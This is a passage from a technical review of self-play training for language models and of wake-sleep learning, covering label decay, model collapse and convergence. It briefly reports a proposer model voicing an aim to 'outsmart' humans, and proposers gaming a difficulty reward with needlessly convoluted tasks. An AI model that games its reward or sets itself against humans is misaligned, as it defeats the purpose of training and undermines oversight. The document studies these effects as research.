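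Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and a version of it specialized in code. They tested both on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks. The general model's average rose from 39.8 to 46.8 and the code model's from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model in their tests had trained on 57,000 problems from human sources and scored 48.6. Mathematics scores rose more than programming scores (15.2 points against 5.0 for the code model), even though every practice task was a program.

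Larger models gained more. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the other two kept improving. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from another family, gained only 3.2 points.

The tasks became more complex and more varied during training. Zhao and colleagues measured variety by how much a new program's structure differed from earlier ones and how rarely its answer had occurred before. Both measures rose, although the reward did not include them. But when the solver had to rebuild a program from examples, its version was usually simpler than the proposer's, which suggests that the proposer had learned to make some programs needlessly convoluted.

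In one case, a proposer based on Llama wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". It had been prompted to write puzzles that are hard to solve, but Zhao and colleagues take such remarks as a sign that these systems still need oversight.

### Answers by majority vote: R-Zero

R-Zero applies the idea to mathematics problems written in ordinary language, which no program can check. It starts with two copies of the same model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. In each round, the proposer trains for five steps on the reward above, minus a penalty for repetition. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are near-copies of each other, the penalty for each of them is 0.25. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question if its most common answer appears three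 to seven times, treats that answer as correct, and trains the solver on these question-answer pairs for 15 steps.

Huang and colleagues tested the solver on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds. The table compares their results with those of Absolute Zero's general model, whose scores also include programming. The middle column shows the results when the solver learns but the proposer does not.

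| System and base model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero, OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

For Absolute Zero, an untrained proposer achieved 80% of the gain, so the difficulty reward contributed little. Omitting the six earlier tasks from the prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8. In R-Zero, the untrained proposer achieved at most a third of the gain for three of the four models. The two results are not fully comparable, because Absolute Zero uses one model for both roles, so its untrained proposer still benefited from what the solver learned.

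R-Zero also needs variety in its questions. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the 4B model's mathematics score by more than three points. Removing the filter on agreement lowered that score by less than two points, but reduced the average on three general reasoning benchmarks from 31.2 to 26.7.

The 4B model did surprisingly well when trained on its own questions, averaging 49.9 on the same mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.6 when trained on a set of problems with human labels.

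But the labels got worse with every round. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated the answers of a stronger model, GPT-4o, as correct. A fixed version of the solver got 59%, 53% and 47% of them right, so the questions were getting harder. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%.

The design partly causes this decline. The reward favours questions on which the solver's answers are split, and the filter discards those on which eight or more answers agree. A split vote is weak evidence for a label, so the system selects the questions for which its own labels are least reliable.

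A separate measurement, with Google's Gemini as the judge, included a fourth round. Over the four rounds, label accuracy was 71%, 56%, 49% and 42%, while the 4B model's mathematics score was 48.1, 48.4, 49.1 and 46.5. The solver therefore still improved in the third round, when about half its labels were wrong. Models of other sizes also declined eventually, the smaller ones sooner. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were still correct. Because the decline began at different levels of label accuracy, Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause. They suspect model collapse, the gradual loss of diversity in a model that trains on its own output.

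Results were worse when one model filled both roles. Performance peaked after the first round, and label accuracy fell to 33% by the third. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but Python supplies its labels, so this overconfidence cannot affect them.

### Runs that stall and runs that keep improving

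*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes R-Zero's pattern of decline across several systems, which improve rapidly at first and then become unstable as the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. Later work has looked for the cause in the tasks that enter training, their relevance to a goal, and the lack of new information.

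Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how the choice of tasks affects training. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict the output of programs it wrote itself, starting from an accuracy of 14%. Some runs had a gate that admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. In these runs, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with its own other answers. In runs without the gate, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations of rewards tested.

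The runs without a gate failed in two ways. When they rewarded agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. When they rewarded the true output, the training pool filled with programs whose output changed each time they ran, so there was no right answer to learn.

Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every program has exactly one output. Without a gate, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. A reliable checker prevented the collapse here, but the solver improved only when the gate was also in place.

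When the gate let through 5% of the invalid programs, the damage was easy to miss because test accuracy hardly changed, even though agreement among the solver's answers rose well above their true accuracy on the training tasks. When the gate let through 40%, test accuracy on the task fell to 0.4%. These results fit R-Zero's decline, since R-Zero's filter checks only whether answers agree and cannot independently check whether a question makes sense.

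However, a strict gate did not sustain progress. Learning was fast for about the first 160 steps, slowed while the solver reused old tasks, and then stopped. By then, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the pool, mainly because few had a suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, kept a run going for 200 rounds by tying the proposer to a goal. They gave a 7B model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. For each theorem the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. The proposer's reward is 1 − s multiplied by a score from the guide, another copy of the model that rates how relevant and how clearly stated the new theorem is. The easiest 30% of tasks and unsolved tasks earn no reward.

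Without the guide, the proposer learned to exploit the difficulty reward by writing long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with less than 10% of the originals, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove many of them, so it had more to train on than in the full system, but it proved fewer of the target theorems. This is the tendency towards needless complexity that Absolute Zero's programs had already shown, after a much longer run.

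Other comparisons show which parts mattered most:

- A proposer that did not see the unproved theorems, and had no guide, was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.
- A proposer that saw them but did not train was better than that, but the solver soon mastered its questions and ran out of useful practice.
- Removing only the guide lowered the estimated final share of proved theorems from 67.1% to 65.5%. This is a small difference, given that Bailey and colleagues treat anything under 1.1 points with caution.

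The unproved theorems therefore contributed more than the guide, at least over this length of training. The full system's estimated final share of theorems proved was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Its 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each.

Variety in the solver's answers also matters. When Bailey and colleagues used a training method that made the solver's answers nearly deterministic, almost every task had a success rate of 0% or 100%. Such tasks earn nothing under a difficulty reward, so the proposer stopped learning.

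SPICE brings in new information from documents. The proposer receives a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. An early proposer used a passage about the solar system to write a question about the diameter of the Moon. A later one used the same passage to write a question that requires several steps of reasoning. It described an alien planet with perfect eclipses, and the solver had to find the distance to the planet's star.

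Liu and colleagues trained four models this way, and all improved more than with R-Zero or Absolute Zero. Qwen3-4B's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 40.7 for Absolute Zero. With a fixed 32B model as the proposer, the average was 43.0, so a proposer that adapted to the solver helped more than a stronger one that didn't. In a separate comparison, the score was 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without.

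Both roles also kept improving. Later proposers reduced a fixed solver's success rate from 55% to 35%, and later solvers raised the success rate on a fixed proposer's tasks from 55% to 85%.

Liu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the reward formulas, changing only the formula. Absolute Zero's reward gave averages of 48.2 in mathematics and 30.8 in general reasoning, R-Zero's gave 50.0 and 33.9, and their own gave 50.6 and 35.0. This supports aiming for a success rate of about 50%, where both R-Zero's reward and their own peak. However, the difference between those two rewards is small, and the comparison used a single base model.

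Documents make the answers more reliable but do not guarantee that they are correct, since the model still writes the question and interprets the passage. *CasePlay* (2026), which uses medical case reports, therefore adds a separate judge to score each question's quality. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a similar system for open-ended tasks, in which a frozen copy of the original model writes the marking criteria and grades the responses, so the grades can be no better than that model's judgement. For long tasks with many steps, *Explorer-Zero* (2026) is stricter and discards any task whose completion it cannot verify. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human examples to R-Zero's loop to keep its questions grounded.

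The runs that kept improving combined a trustworthy source of answers with material that the model had not invented, such as documents or unsolved theorems. A trustworthy source seems necessary for stability, but Pu's stalled runs suggest that it is not enough for lasting progress. *MM-Zero* (2026) fits this pattern less well. It trained models on images and text without outside data, and average accuracy was still rising after five rounds, at 56.6%. But five rounds is a short run, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models start to decline later, so this model may not have reached its limit.

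Difficulty may also be the wrong thing to reward. Bailey's convoluted theorems were hard enough to earn a reward, and the solver could learn to prove them, but learning to do so did not help it with anything else. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the proposer for the direction in which a task moves the solver.

### What carries over to inference networks

The findings about labels apply most directly to inference networks. R-Zero trains its solver on a vote among the solver's own answers, much as the wake update trains an inference network on its own guesses. The wake update has an advantage because the generative model scores every guess, whereas nothing outside R-Zero's solver scores the votes.

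The solver's reward does not carry over, because it is given for any right answer, while an inference network has to match the posterior. Suppose a program adds two dice and returns 7. Six equally likely rolls give that total, so an inference network should assign each a probability of one sixth. Absolute Zero accepts any input that produces the output, so a solver that always answers "3 and 4" earns the full reward. For a ringing alarm, such a reward would favour always answering "no fault", and so would DreamCoder's training on the best program. That answer is right 85% of the time, while answers sampled from the exact posterior are right 74% of the time. Rewarding the log probability that the network gives to the true cause would avoid this, but that is already the sleep phase's objective.

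A difficulty reward for the proposer can also distort the answers. Suppose the network has learned the exact posterior, and training weights each fantasy by 1 − s, where s is the network's probability for the true cause. Of the 58.5 ringing alarms in 1,000 fantasies, the 9 with a fault are weighted 0.846 each and the 49.5 without are weighted 0.154. Both groups then have a total weight of 7.6, so the network would learn that half of all ringing alarms have a fault. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because it admits only programs with one fixed output. The alarm would not meet that condition because it sometimes rings without a fault.

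Selecting fantasies by the observation alone would leave the answers correct, as in the earlier example of filtered dreams. But one still has to decide which observations are hard, and a high error rate does not show that there is anything left to learn. Even with the exact posterior, the average sleep loss is 0.43 for a ringing alarm and 0.008 for a silent one, because the cause of a ringing alarm remains uncertain. A proposer rewarded for high loss would keep choosing ringing alarms after the network had learned everything about them. The useful measure of difficulty would be the divergence between the network's answer and the posterior, which is usually impossible to compute.

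## Does training drift as the generative model changes?

McNamara, Loper and Regier's guarantee for the sleep phase holds for a fixed generative model. In wake-sleep training, every wake phase changes that model, and with it both the fantasies and their correct answers. The inference network can therefore lag, giving answers that were right for an earlier version of the model. Its errors can also feed back into the model, which learns from causes that the network proposes. The lag disappears if the model stops changing, but the feedback can change which model training ends with.

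### Lag

Suppose the wake phase raises the fault rate in the alarm example from 0.01 to 0.3. A fault and a ringing alarm now occur together with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and a false alarm with probability 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The posterior probability of a fault given a ringing alarm rises from 0.154 to 0.885, but a network trained on the earlier fantasies still outputs 0.154. The mix of queries also changes, since the alarm rings in 30.5% of the new fantasies, compared with 5.85% of the old ones.

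How far the network falls behind depends on how fast the wake and sleep phases learn. In log-odds, the correct answer moves as far as the fault rate does, which is 3.75 here. Suppose the wake phase moves the correct answer by 0.01 per step and the sleep phase closes 5% of the remaining gap per step. The gap grows until it levels off at 0.2, where 5% of it equals 0.01. When the fault rate reaches 0.3, the network answers about 0.86 instead of the correct 0.885. If the sleep phase closed only 0.5% of the gap per step, the network would answer about 0.59 at that point. It would catch up later if the fault rate stayed at 0.3.

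One way to keep the inference network from lagging behind the generative model is to run more sleep steps for each wake step. *Natural Reweighted Wake-Sleep* compares the standard algorithm with a version that sleeps until the network has converged. The longer sleep reduced the number of iterations needed, but the standard algorithm was still faster in elapsed time. GFlowNet-EM takes a middle course by pausing updates to the grammar while the network's average loss is high.

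### Feedback

The wake phase raises the evidence lower bound at real observations while q stays fixed. For one observation, the bound is:

B(x) = E over q(z | x) of [log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)]

Now write p(x, z) as p(x) p(z | x). The term log p(x) does not depend on z, so it comes out of the average, and what remains is the reverse KL with a minus sign:

B(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) || p(z | x))

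A change to the generative model can raise this bound by making the real observation more probable, or by moving the model's posterior closer to the network's answer, q, even if that answer is poor. If q already equals the posterior, the KL is zero and stays practically zero after a very small change to the model, so the wake phase follows the likelihood alone. Otherwise, the model may sacrifice some likelihood, or some accuracy about the causes, to get a posterior that the network can match.

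Hinton and colleagues considered this effect an advantage of the algorithm, but the alarm example shows how harmful it can be. Suppose again that the network must output the same fault probability whether or not the alarm rings, and that it outputs 0.01. If the generative model is correct, the reverse KL averages 0.020 over real observations and the negative of the bound averages 0.243. Another model, in which the alarm rings with probability 0.0585 whether or not there is a fault, predicts the alarm equally well. Its posterior is 0.01 for every observation, which matches the network's output exactly, so the reverse KL is zero and the negative bound averages 0.223.

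The wake phase therefore moves towards the second model. The network assigns faults to real observations at random, so faults and alarms are unrelated in the model's training pairs. The sleep phase then leaves the network unchanged, because 1% of the new model's fantasies contain a fault whether or not the alarm rings. The two networks are consistent with each other and the model predicts alarms as well as before, but a ringing alarm no longer gives any information about faults. In branch-pruning, a related failure that Le and colleagues observed in their mixture of clusters, the model loses causes that the network has stopped proposing.

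In *Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models*, Vértes and Sahani observed a similar pull in trained models. They generated data from a known model with two layers of latent variables and started several learning methods at its true parameters. A standard variational autoencoder and an importance-weighted one with up to 50 samples both moved away from those parameters. The trained models' fantasies lost the data's heavy tails and the strong negative correlation between latent variables. For one data point, they also computed the learned models' posteriors with a long sampling run that did not use the inference networks. These posteriors looked more like Gaussians than the true one did, and the inference networks could propose only Gaussians. Neither method is wake-sleep, but both train the generative model through a bound that depends on an inference network,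 as the wake phase does.

### Why the usual convergence proof fails

Wake-sleep resembles expectation maximization (EM), in which neither step can lower the likelihood. The E-step sets q to the exact posterior, so the bound equals the log-likelihood. The M-step then changes the generative model to raise the bound.

The wake phase is a gradient version of the M-step, but the sleep phase differs from the E-step because it reduces the forward KL instead of the reverse KL. If the network cannot represent the posterior, a sleep phase can lower the bound. In the earlier example, two possible causes each have a prior probability of 0.1. A network that always proposes the first cause alone has a bound of log 0.09 = −2.41, against a log-likelihood of log 0.19 = −1.66. The sleep phase instead trains two independent units, which sometimes propose neither cause. That is impossible under the model, so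 the bound falls to minus infinity. More fantasies would not help, because this is already the best fit for such a network under the forward KL.

Neal and Dayan (1997), in *Factor Analysis Using Delta-Rule Wake-Sleep Learning*, applied the algorithm to a model without this problem. Factor analysis explains correlations between observed numbers by hidden factors. With a single factor y, the model is:

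x = g y + noise

Here y has a standard Gaussian distribution, g contains a loading for each observed variable, and each observed variable has its own noise variance. The inference network estimates y as r · x, where r contains the recognition weights, and adds Gaussian noise with variance s². The true posterior has this form, so the network can represent it. Both phases use the delta rule. Neal and Dayan proposed the method as a plausible model of how activity changes connections in the cortex. It seemed to work in practice, but they had no proof that it converges.

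Ikeda, Amari and Nakahara gave a proof for one factor in *Convergence of The Wake-Sleep Algorithm*. They confirmed that similarity to EM is not enough, because the two phases follow the gradients of different KL divergences. They then treated training as a continuous process and tracked the reverse KL between the two complete models. By their calculation, changes in the loadings, noise variances and recognition weights never increase it, but changes in s² can. This is because the sleep phase moves s² towards the network's mean squared error on fantasies, whereas the reverse KL is lowest when s² equals the posterior variance.

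The sleep phase can temporarily worsen the bound. With one observed variable, a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance is 0.5. If the recognition weight is 0, the mean squared error is 1, so the sleep phase raises a recognition variance s² of 0.7 towards 1. This moves s² further from the posterior variance, and the bound gets worse. But the recognition weight moves towards its correct value of 0.5 whatever s² is, and at that weight the mean squared error is also 0.5. Training still reaches the maximum-likelihood model.

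With several observed variables, the argument needs more care than Ikeda and colleagues give it, because the effect of the recognition weights depends on the product of two covariance matrices, one for the data and one for the fantasies. If the two matrices differ greatly, their product can have the wrong sign, so the proof is most convincing once the fantasies resemble the data.

### When wake-sleep becomes gradient descent

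Ikeda and colleagues attribute wake-sleep's success on factor analysis to the network's ability to represent the generative model's posterior, a condition that also applies to other models. When it holds, the same network parameters minimize both directions of the KL divergence. If the algorithm also "sleeps well", meaning that it runs each sleep phase to convergence, the sleep phase does the same job as the E-step, and the procedure becomes generalized EM, in which the M-step only has to improve the bound instead of maximizing it. In a simple failure case they describe, the network passes r · x through a nonlinear function before returning an estimate. It then generally can't represent the posterior, so the two KL divergences have different minima and wake-sleep does not converge to the maximum-likelihood model.

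Ay (2020), in *On the Locality of the Natural Gradient for Deep Learning*, reaches the same condition from the likelihood. The gradient of the log-likelihood is an average over the exact posterior:

∇ log p(x) = E over p(z | x) of [∇ log p(x, z)]

The wake phase computes this average with q in place of the posterior. If q matches the posterior exactly, the wake step follows the likelihood gradient. Each wake step changes the posterior slightly, so the sleep phase has to make q exact again before the next one. Wake-sleep has no single objective that both networks descend, but when q adapts fast enough relative to p to be exact at every wake step, the algorithm is ordinary gradient descent on the divergence between the data and the generative model.

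Fast adaptation removes lag but not the feedback that comes from limited capacity. The network that gives the same answer to every alarm would pull the model towards uninformative alarms however long the sleep phase lasted. Ay acknowledges that a network able to represent every posterior might need very many connections. In practice, people usually choose an inference network about the size of the generative model, and a network of that size may not be able to represent every posterior.

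Most other results describe what happens near a solution. If the generative model matches the data and the inference network matches the model's posterior, both phases are at their optimum. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) describes wake-sleep as approximately optimizing one network at a time, and the approximation improves as training nears that shared optimum. According to Hewitt and colleagues, optima of the evidence lower bound are fixed points of wake-sleep and its reweighted version when the network is expressive enough. Training stays at a fixed point once it gets there, but they agree that it might not get there, although they call this "rarely a problem in practice". There is still no general guarantee of convergence, and *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) repeats, citing Neal and Dayan, that wake-sleep need not converge to a maximum of the likelihood.

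### Giving the network a richer way to answer

Because feedback comes from posteriors that the network cannot express, Vértes and Sahani had the network output the posterior averages of many functions T_i(z) of the latent variables, instead of a distribution from a fixed family. Each function passes a random weighted sum of the latent variables through an S-shaped curve. They call this representation a distributed distributional code.

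In the sleep phase, the network receives a fantasy's observation and predicts T_i(z) for the true causes z that generated it. Training minimizes the squared error, which is lowest when the prediction is the average of T_i(z) over the posterior, whatever the posterior's shape.

An example with two possible causes shows what the extra functions add. Suppose the network outputs three averages: the probability of the first cause (10/19), of the second (10/19), and of both together (1/19). The probability of neither cause is then 1 − 10/19 − 10/19 + 1/19 = 0, which is correct. The original Helmholtz machine outputs only the first two averages.

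The wake phase uses the posterior average of ∇ log p(x, z) to update the generative model. The algorithm approximates the parts of this gradient that depend on z by weighted sums of the functions T_i(z), fitting the weights on sleep samples. Because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, the algorithm can then apply the same weights to the posterior averages of T_i(z), which the network supplies. The generative model can therefore learn without sampling possible causes of real observations.

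In the experiment that started every method at the true parameters, the new method's fantasies continued to match the data. Vértes and Sahani measured the match by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples that is zero when their distributions are the same. Over 25 artificial datasets, the new method's MMD was significantly lower than either autoencoder's. For five sizes of model trained on 16 × 16 patches of natural images, its MMD was between 0.003 and 0.039, while the importance-weighted autoencoder's was between 0.075 and 0.247. For a model of handwritten digits with three layers of 200 binary latent variables, the new method's MMD was 0.0006, compared with 0.002 for VIMCO with 50 samples.

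These experiments do not include the original wake-sleep algorithm, so they do not show how much of its drift the richer answers remove. The network still learns from fantasies, so it can lag behind the generative model, and early in training it trains on unrealistic observations.

### Estimating the likelihood gradient directly

Wenliang and colleagues go further and leave out the posterior. The wake phase uses the posterior only to compute the average in Ay's gradient formula, so they train a regression to predict that average from x.

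Each step begins with a sleep phase that samples pairs (z, x) from the current generative model and computes ∇ log p(x, z) for each pair. A least-squares regression from x to these gradients estimates their average over the posterior, which is exactly ∇ log p(x). The wake phase applies the regression to real observations and moves the generative model along the predicted gradient. (In practice, the regression predicts log p(x, z) as a function of the model's parameters, and the program differentiates the result, which is easier to compute.)

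If the parameter in the alarm example is the log-odds of a fault, the gradient for a fantasy is 1 − 0.01 when it contains a fault and 0 − 0.01 when it doesn't. The gradient averages 0.154 − 0.01 = 0.144 over fantasies with a ringing alarm and −0.009 over those with a silent alarm. If real alarms ring on 5.85% of days, the two contributions cancel and the model's fault rate doesn't change. If they ring on 10% of days, the average gradient is 0.1 × 0.144 − 0.9 × 0.009, or about 0.006, so the wake phase raises the fault rate. No network has to propose faults in this calculation, so a network's restricted answers can't bias the model.

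Lag is also a smaller problem because the method uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts a weighted combination of the sampled values and has an exact solution. The method can solve the main part of the regression again for every version of the model, although some kernel settings still adapt gradually.

One mismatch remains, because the regression learns from fantasies but has to work on real observations. Wenliang and colleagues start the generative model with a lot of noise, so that its fantasies spread more widely than the data. They expect the noise to keep the fantasies covering the data during training, because maximum likelihood penalizes a model that is too narrow. This was enough in their experiments, but they say the question needs further study.

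In a small test where importance sampling could supply nearly exact gradients, the regression was generally more accurate than a factorized Gaussian posterior fitted separately to each observation. When the observations had very little noise, the regression's estimates were noisier but less biased than the Gaussian's. Another test compared image models trained on six datasets, with ten runs per method, by how far their generated images were from real ones (the Fréchet inception distance). The version of the regression that adapts its kernel beat the other likelihood-based methods, including reweighted wake-sleep, on three of the six datasets: black-and-white digits, clothing images, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

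The computation required for the regression limits how many sleep samples it can use. The regression can only predict combinations of the gradients from those samples, and the true gradient may not be one of these combinations. The method also doesn't produce an inference network along with the generative model. Anyone who wants fast inference still has to train one, but can do so after the generative model has stopped changing, which is the case McNamara and colleagues' guarantee covers.

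### Model collapse: a generative model trained on its own output

A more familiar kind of drift occurs when a generative model trains on samples from an earlier version of itself. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the loss of performance over generations as synthetic data enter the training set, and calls it inevitable when the set contains no real data.

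Random error alone can cause drift. Suppose a model starts with the correct fault rate of 0.01, generates 1,000 records with their causes, estimates a new rate from these records alone, and repeats. The first batch should contain about ten faults but might contain seven or fourteen, and the next generation starts from whatever rate results. If a batch contains no faults, the estimated rate is 0 and faults never return. After 100 generations, about four in five runs no longer produce faults. Rare cases disappear first, and *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise describes a loss of the tails of the distribution.

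The error stays bounded if the training set accumulates instead of being replaced. Suppose the set starts with 1,000 real records, 1,000 synthetic ones are added in each generation, and the rate is estimated from all of them. The first synthetic batch makes up half of the set, the next a third, and the next a quarter, so each new batch's random error affects the estimate less. The total variance is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = 1.64 times the variance of an estimate from the real records alone. The typical error never exceeds 0.004, even after 100 generations, when only 1% of the records are real. With replacement, it would be 0.031 by then, three times the rate.

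*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves a result of this kind for repeatedly fitted Gaussians and gives a criterion that separates collapse from stability. The conditions seem to be stricter for a wider range of parametric models. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) summarizes work by Barzilai and Shamir in which accumulation keeps the estimates consistent only under certain conditions, including a growing initial sample of real data.

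Another approach mixes some fresh real data into every generation. Suppose a share α of the data is real and each round of fitting adds an error e in the same direction. The deviation d from the truth then becomes (1 − α)d + e after each round, and it levels off at e/α. The final deviation is ten times the error of one round if 10% of the data are real, and a thousand times if 0.1% are. This helps explain why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) can report both that small fixed shares of real data are not enough and that sufficient human data prevent collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example of such an error in image-generating models. Truncation error, which comes from cutting the diffusion process short, alone can make the model drift progressively from the data, even with fresh real data in each round.

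Findings about mixtures still look contradictory. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, while other studies find that mixing avoids collapse completely. This is probably partly because studies define collapse differently. In the accumulating example, the error never grows large, so by one definition there is no collapse. But the error doesn't shrink either, however many synthetic records arrive, whereas 100,000 additional real records would have reduced it to about a tenth.

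### How far real observations protect wake-sleep

In wake-sleep, fantasies (samples from the generative model) train only the inference network. The generative model learns from real observations in every wake phase, so if its fantasies contain too few ringing alarms, training on the real observations corrects this. This prevents the feedback loop that causes model collapse for everything that the observations determine.

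However, only the observation in each wake-phase training pair is real. The network proposes the causes, using what it learned from the model's own samples. Many combinations of fault rates and alarm settings predict the same frequency of alarms, and real observations can't correct errors that shift the model from one of these combinations to another. Random errors in the proposed causes can therefore accumulate from one wake phase to the next, much as they do when a model's samples replace its training data. Real observations protect better against this drift in models where different causes produce different patterns in the data.

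The generative model can drift if it also trains on fantasies. This applies to a language model that learns from conversations it wrote itself. It also applies to one that acts as both proposer and solver and takes its labels from a vote, as in the R-Zero runs where label accuracy kept falling. A single network with both roles can avoid this if something outside it supplies the data or the answers, as Python did for Absolute Zero.

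### Measuring drift in a running system

Lag is the easier of the two effects to measure. Researchers can freeze a copy of the generative model, train a copy of the network on fresh fantasies from it, and record how far the sleep loss falls. In the example where the fault rate rose to 0.3, the outdated network has a loss of 0.72, which drops to 0.23 with further training. The difference of 0.49 is the average forward KL caused by the lag. The loss alone would be misleading, because even a perfect network's loss rises from 0.033 to 0.23 when the fault rate rises.

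Comparing fantasies with held-out real data shows whether the generative model is moving away from the observations. Vértes and Sahani used the MMD for this, and Hinton and colleagues could calculate the divergence exactly in their bars experiment. Counting how often each cause occurs in the fantasies would also reveal branch-pruning, since the pruned causes would become rare and then vanish.

Feedback is harder to detect because it shrinks the gap between the log-likelihood and its lower bound, which is the most natural measure of the network's accuracy. The gap can be estimated by comparing the bound with a long sampling run. A large gap shows that the network approximates the posterior poorly, but a small one may mean either that the network has learned the posterior or that training has changed the model's posterior to fit the network. Hinton and colleagues gave the second explanation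 for the small gap in their bars experiment. The effect did no harm there, because the model also reproduced the images almost perfectly and its hidden units corresponded to real bars.

If a system's causes are unknown, one test is to replace the inference network with a more flexible one, continue training, and see whether the generative model's posteriors change. A more direct test is to check the model against a few real cases in which someone has established the cause. The model with uninformative alarms passes the other checks, since it predicts how often alarms ring and the network matches its posterior exactly. But it would predict one fault among 100 machines with ringing alarms, and engineers who opened those machines would find about fifteen.

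## Do self-generated questions favour what is already easy?

The sleep phase trains the inference network on each observation about as often as the generative model produces it. A common objection is that this concentrates training on easy questions. The objection combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that the generated observations are common cases, that common cases are easy, and that training on a case the network already handles well wastes computation.

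### Common cases under the model

The sleep phase samples fantasies from the generative model, so most of them are common cases. Suppose one network monitors five independent machines like the one in the alarm example. All five alarms are silent in 74% of fantasies, and exactly one rings in another 23%. All five ring with probability 0.0585⁵, or about once in 1.5 million fantasies.

An engineer is much more likely to consult the network when five alarms are ringing than when none is, so training may almost never include the most urgent question. In *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, Dasgupta (2019) also distinguishes how often something is asked about from how often it is observed, using the example of a child who keeps asking about the reproductive habits of squirrels, which few people ever see.

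A mistake on such a question would barely change the training loss. If the network gave each machine a fault probability of 0.01 instead of the correct 0.154 when all five alarms rang, the forward KL for that pattern would be 1.44, but the average sleep loss would rise by only about one millionth.

However, a rare question can be easy. The five machines are independent, so the correct answer for each is the same as if its alarm had rung alone. A network that has learned to treat each alarm separately will answer correctly even if it has never seen five ring together. This kind of generalization is essential in larger models. With 100 machines, a typical fantasy has about six ringing alarms, in a combination that almost never recurs.

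Rarity does more harm when a combination of alarms changes the answer for each machine. Suppose a power surge, with a probability of one in a million, sets off all five alarms whether or not anything is wrong. When all five ring, a surge is then a more likely cause than five separate events, and the probability of a fault in each machine is 0.068. A network that extrapolates from single alarms would still answer 0.154, and only about one fantasy in 600,000 would include the five ringing alarms needed to correct it.

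### Common cases that are hard

A silent alarm is common and leaves little doubt about its cause, but sampling from a model does not guarantee that common observations are easy to infer causes from. Suppose a generative model picks two large prime numbers at random and outputs their product. All its fantasies are equally typical, each product has only one pair of prime factors, and every fantasy comes with the right answer. Yet there is no known efficient way for an ordinary computer to factor a large product of this kind, so the network would fail on practically every question it practised.

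Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, prove a general version of this. They assume that one-way functions exist, the most basic assumption in cryptography. A one-way function f is easy to compute but takes more than polynomial time to invert on average. A model can draw a random string s and output f(s), so generating pairs is fast. But a fast, accurate sampler for the posterior of s given f(s) would invert f quickly, so no such sampler can exist. Training a network on more fantasies would not help, because an accurate network would be such a sampler.

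Gupta and colleagues had to modify this construction to cover diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their version hides f(s) in the fine structure of a Gaussian distribution, so that a neural network of moderate size can represent the model. They show that a sampler that is approximately right for 90% of observations would invert the function at least a quarter of the time.

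Rejection sampling, which generates fantasies until one matches the observation, still works, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of measurements. For five ringing alarms, it would need an average of 1.5 million fantasies per match. Gupta and colleagues also show that no method can do much better in general, under the stronger assumption that some one-way function takes exponential time to invert.

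These examples are artificial, and in ordinary models a network is often most accurate on common cases. But the network has also trained most on those cases, so its accuracy doesn't show that they were easy to begin with.

### What practice on mastered cases is worth

The sleep phase corrects the network's log-odds in proportion to its error on each fantasy. Once the network outputs 0.001 for a silent alarm, almost every silent-alarm fantasy produces a correction of about −0.001. With a single machine, 94% of fantasies contain a silent alarm. If half of all fantasies contained a ringing alarm instead, the network would train on ringing alarms about 8.5 times as often in the same number of steps. The claim about wasted computation is correct in this case.

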